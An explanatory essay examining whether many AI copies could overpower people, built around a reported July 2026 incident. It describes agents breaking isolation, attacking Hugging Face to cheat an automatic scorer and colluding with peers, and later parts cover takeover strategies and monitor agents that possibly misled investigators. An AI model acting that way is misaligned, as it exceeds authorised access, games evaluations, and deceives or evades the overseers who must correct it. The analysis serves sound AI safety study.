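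The AIs would also be delayed by work that involves more than thinking. In Karnofsky's account, they recruit human allies, acquire property and build military equipment. Suppose a plan would take people ten years, nine for research and programming and one for building things and waiting for replies. Unlimited thinking speed would shorten it to one year. People would have much less time to notice the plan than if it took ten years, but much more than if every step happened at the speed of computation.

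### The Hugging Face incident

Karnofsky's argument also assumes that copies would work together against people's wishes. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did so when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the attack and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

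OpenAI had been testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate them from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on their message board quickly joined in.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules, so they looked for a way to pass by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

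By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. The attack had produced little that helped the agents trick the scorer. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, and the message board became much quieter towards the end of 13 July. Intrusions into OpenAI's own systems continued after that date, but the investigation didn't cover them.

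This is good evidence that numbers can add something without better judgement. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked their own results on experiments to get information for the rest. New agents could use what earlier ones had learned, much as people do in a human culture.

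It is weaker evidence that AIs would unite against humanity. The agents all wanted to pass the same test, and one OpenAI researcher noted that their training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. They also sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would outnumber the agents on the message board by about 250,000 to one, and they would have to coordinate on something much harder while people tried to stop them.

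### A million copies of the same mistake

Because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, a million of them may not be much wiser than one. Suppose $N$ copies estimate something, such as how a government will respond to a threat, and we average their answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$ (rho), the average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

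$$N_{\text{independent}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between copies' errors is 0.1, averaging the estimates of 100 copies is about as accurate as averaging nine independent estimates, and averaging those of 300 million copies is only as accurate as averaging ten. If the correlation is 0.5, either number of copies is about as accurate as two independent estimates.

The Hugging Face agents shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would read the record of what each agent had done and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues report that it did not. Within hours the group had found a general way to produce the answers, but it then spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. Being copies doesn't fully explain the agents' shared mistake, because they had also read the same paper about the test and spread the false belief by telling one another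 what to expect, as people who work together also do.

Shared mistakes matter much less when the copies divide up work than when they all judge the same question. If a million copies each search a different piece of software for flaws, together they cover far more than one copy could, even if they all overlook the same kinds of flaw. AIs could also reduce shared mistakes by using several different models. But if people found a trick that worked on a model, as amateurs did with superhuman Go programs, it might work on every copy at once.

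Copies of one model might also have the same aims, which may help them cooperate better than people in a large organisation, who have their own ambitions and often distrust one another. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and coordination still broke down at times.

### Who can switch the computers off?

A population of copies exists only as long as its hardware keeps running. When the Hugging Face agents' runs ended, so did their part in the attack. Often both an AI's developer and the cloud company that supplies the hardware could cut it off. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies.

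Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but doesn't find it very comforting. He expects them to bide their time, like the AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario. Meanwhile, they could persuade or threaten people into renting computers for them, or work for themselves while appearing to work for their company. Once they had a secure base with enough weapons or human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

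He says that a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs. Current figures give a rough check. Epoch AI based its estimate of 7 million digital workers on about 480,000 H100-equivalent chips, so a million workers would need about 69,000. OpenAI's computers used about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so a million workers would need about 75 megawatts, roughly the electricity used by 60,000 American homes. A secret building using that much power would be hard to hide, but the computers would be easier to hide inside a large data centre that serves many customers.

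This figure is very uncertain. Across Epoch AI's range for the number of workers, it could be anywhere from less than 2 megawatts to more than 1,000. It would be lower with more efficient models and higher with models that think for longer.

Limiting how many AIs companies run wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Karnofsky argues that a single escaped AI would then find a great deal of computing power that other AIs weren't using. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The rapid growth in demand suggests that companies are instead putting AI to work almost as fast as they can get chips. That leaves fewer chips idle, but it also means that switching off all the AIs would shut down more businesses and public services.

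### People would have AI too

If one group of AIs attacked, people could use other AIs to find and stop it, and would probably have more computing power than the attackers. Of the five leading developers that Epoch AI examined, OpenAI had the most computing power at the end of 2025, about 28% of their total by Epoch AI's median estimates. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power is used outside these five. Copies of any one company's models would therefore have access to less than about 14% of the world's total, unless they captured other hardware or the AIs running on it joined them.

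Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between companies or countries won't help if AIs everywhere have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. The AIs that people were counting on for defence would then side with the other AIs. This reply is valid, but it depends on much more than AIs having human-level ability and running as many copies. AIs from competing developers would also have to want compatible things, find one another and agree on a plan, without enough of them refusing or warning people to stop it.

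The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports this worry, since most of the agents that found the message board joined a project nobody had authorised. But the agents all belonged to one company, and nearly all were copies of one model, so the incident doesn't show whether a rival company's AI, instructed to guard Hugging Face, would have joined them.

It does show how much people may need AI to monitor AI. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, had about 1,300 records of agents' actions, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each had been only a million tokens, one person reading 240,000 tokens a day would have needed more than 20 years to finish. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack,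 and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them about it.
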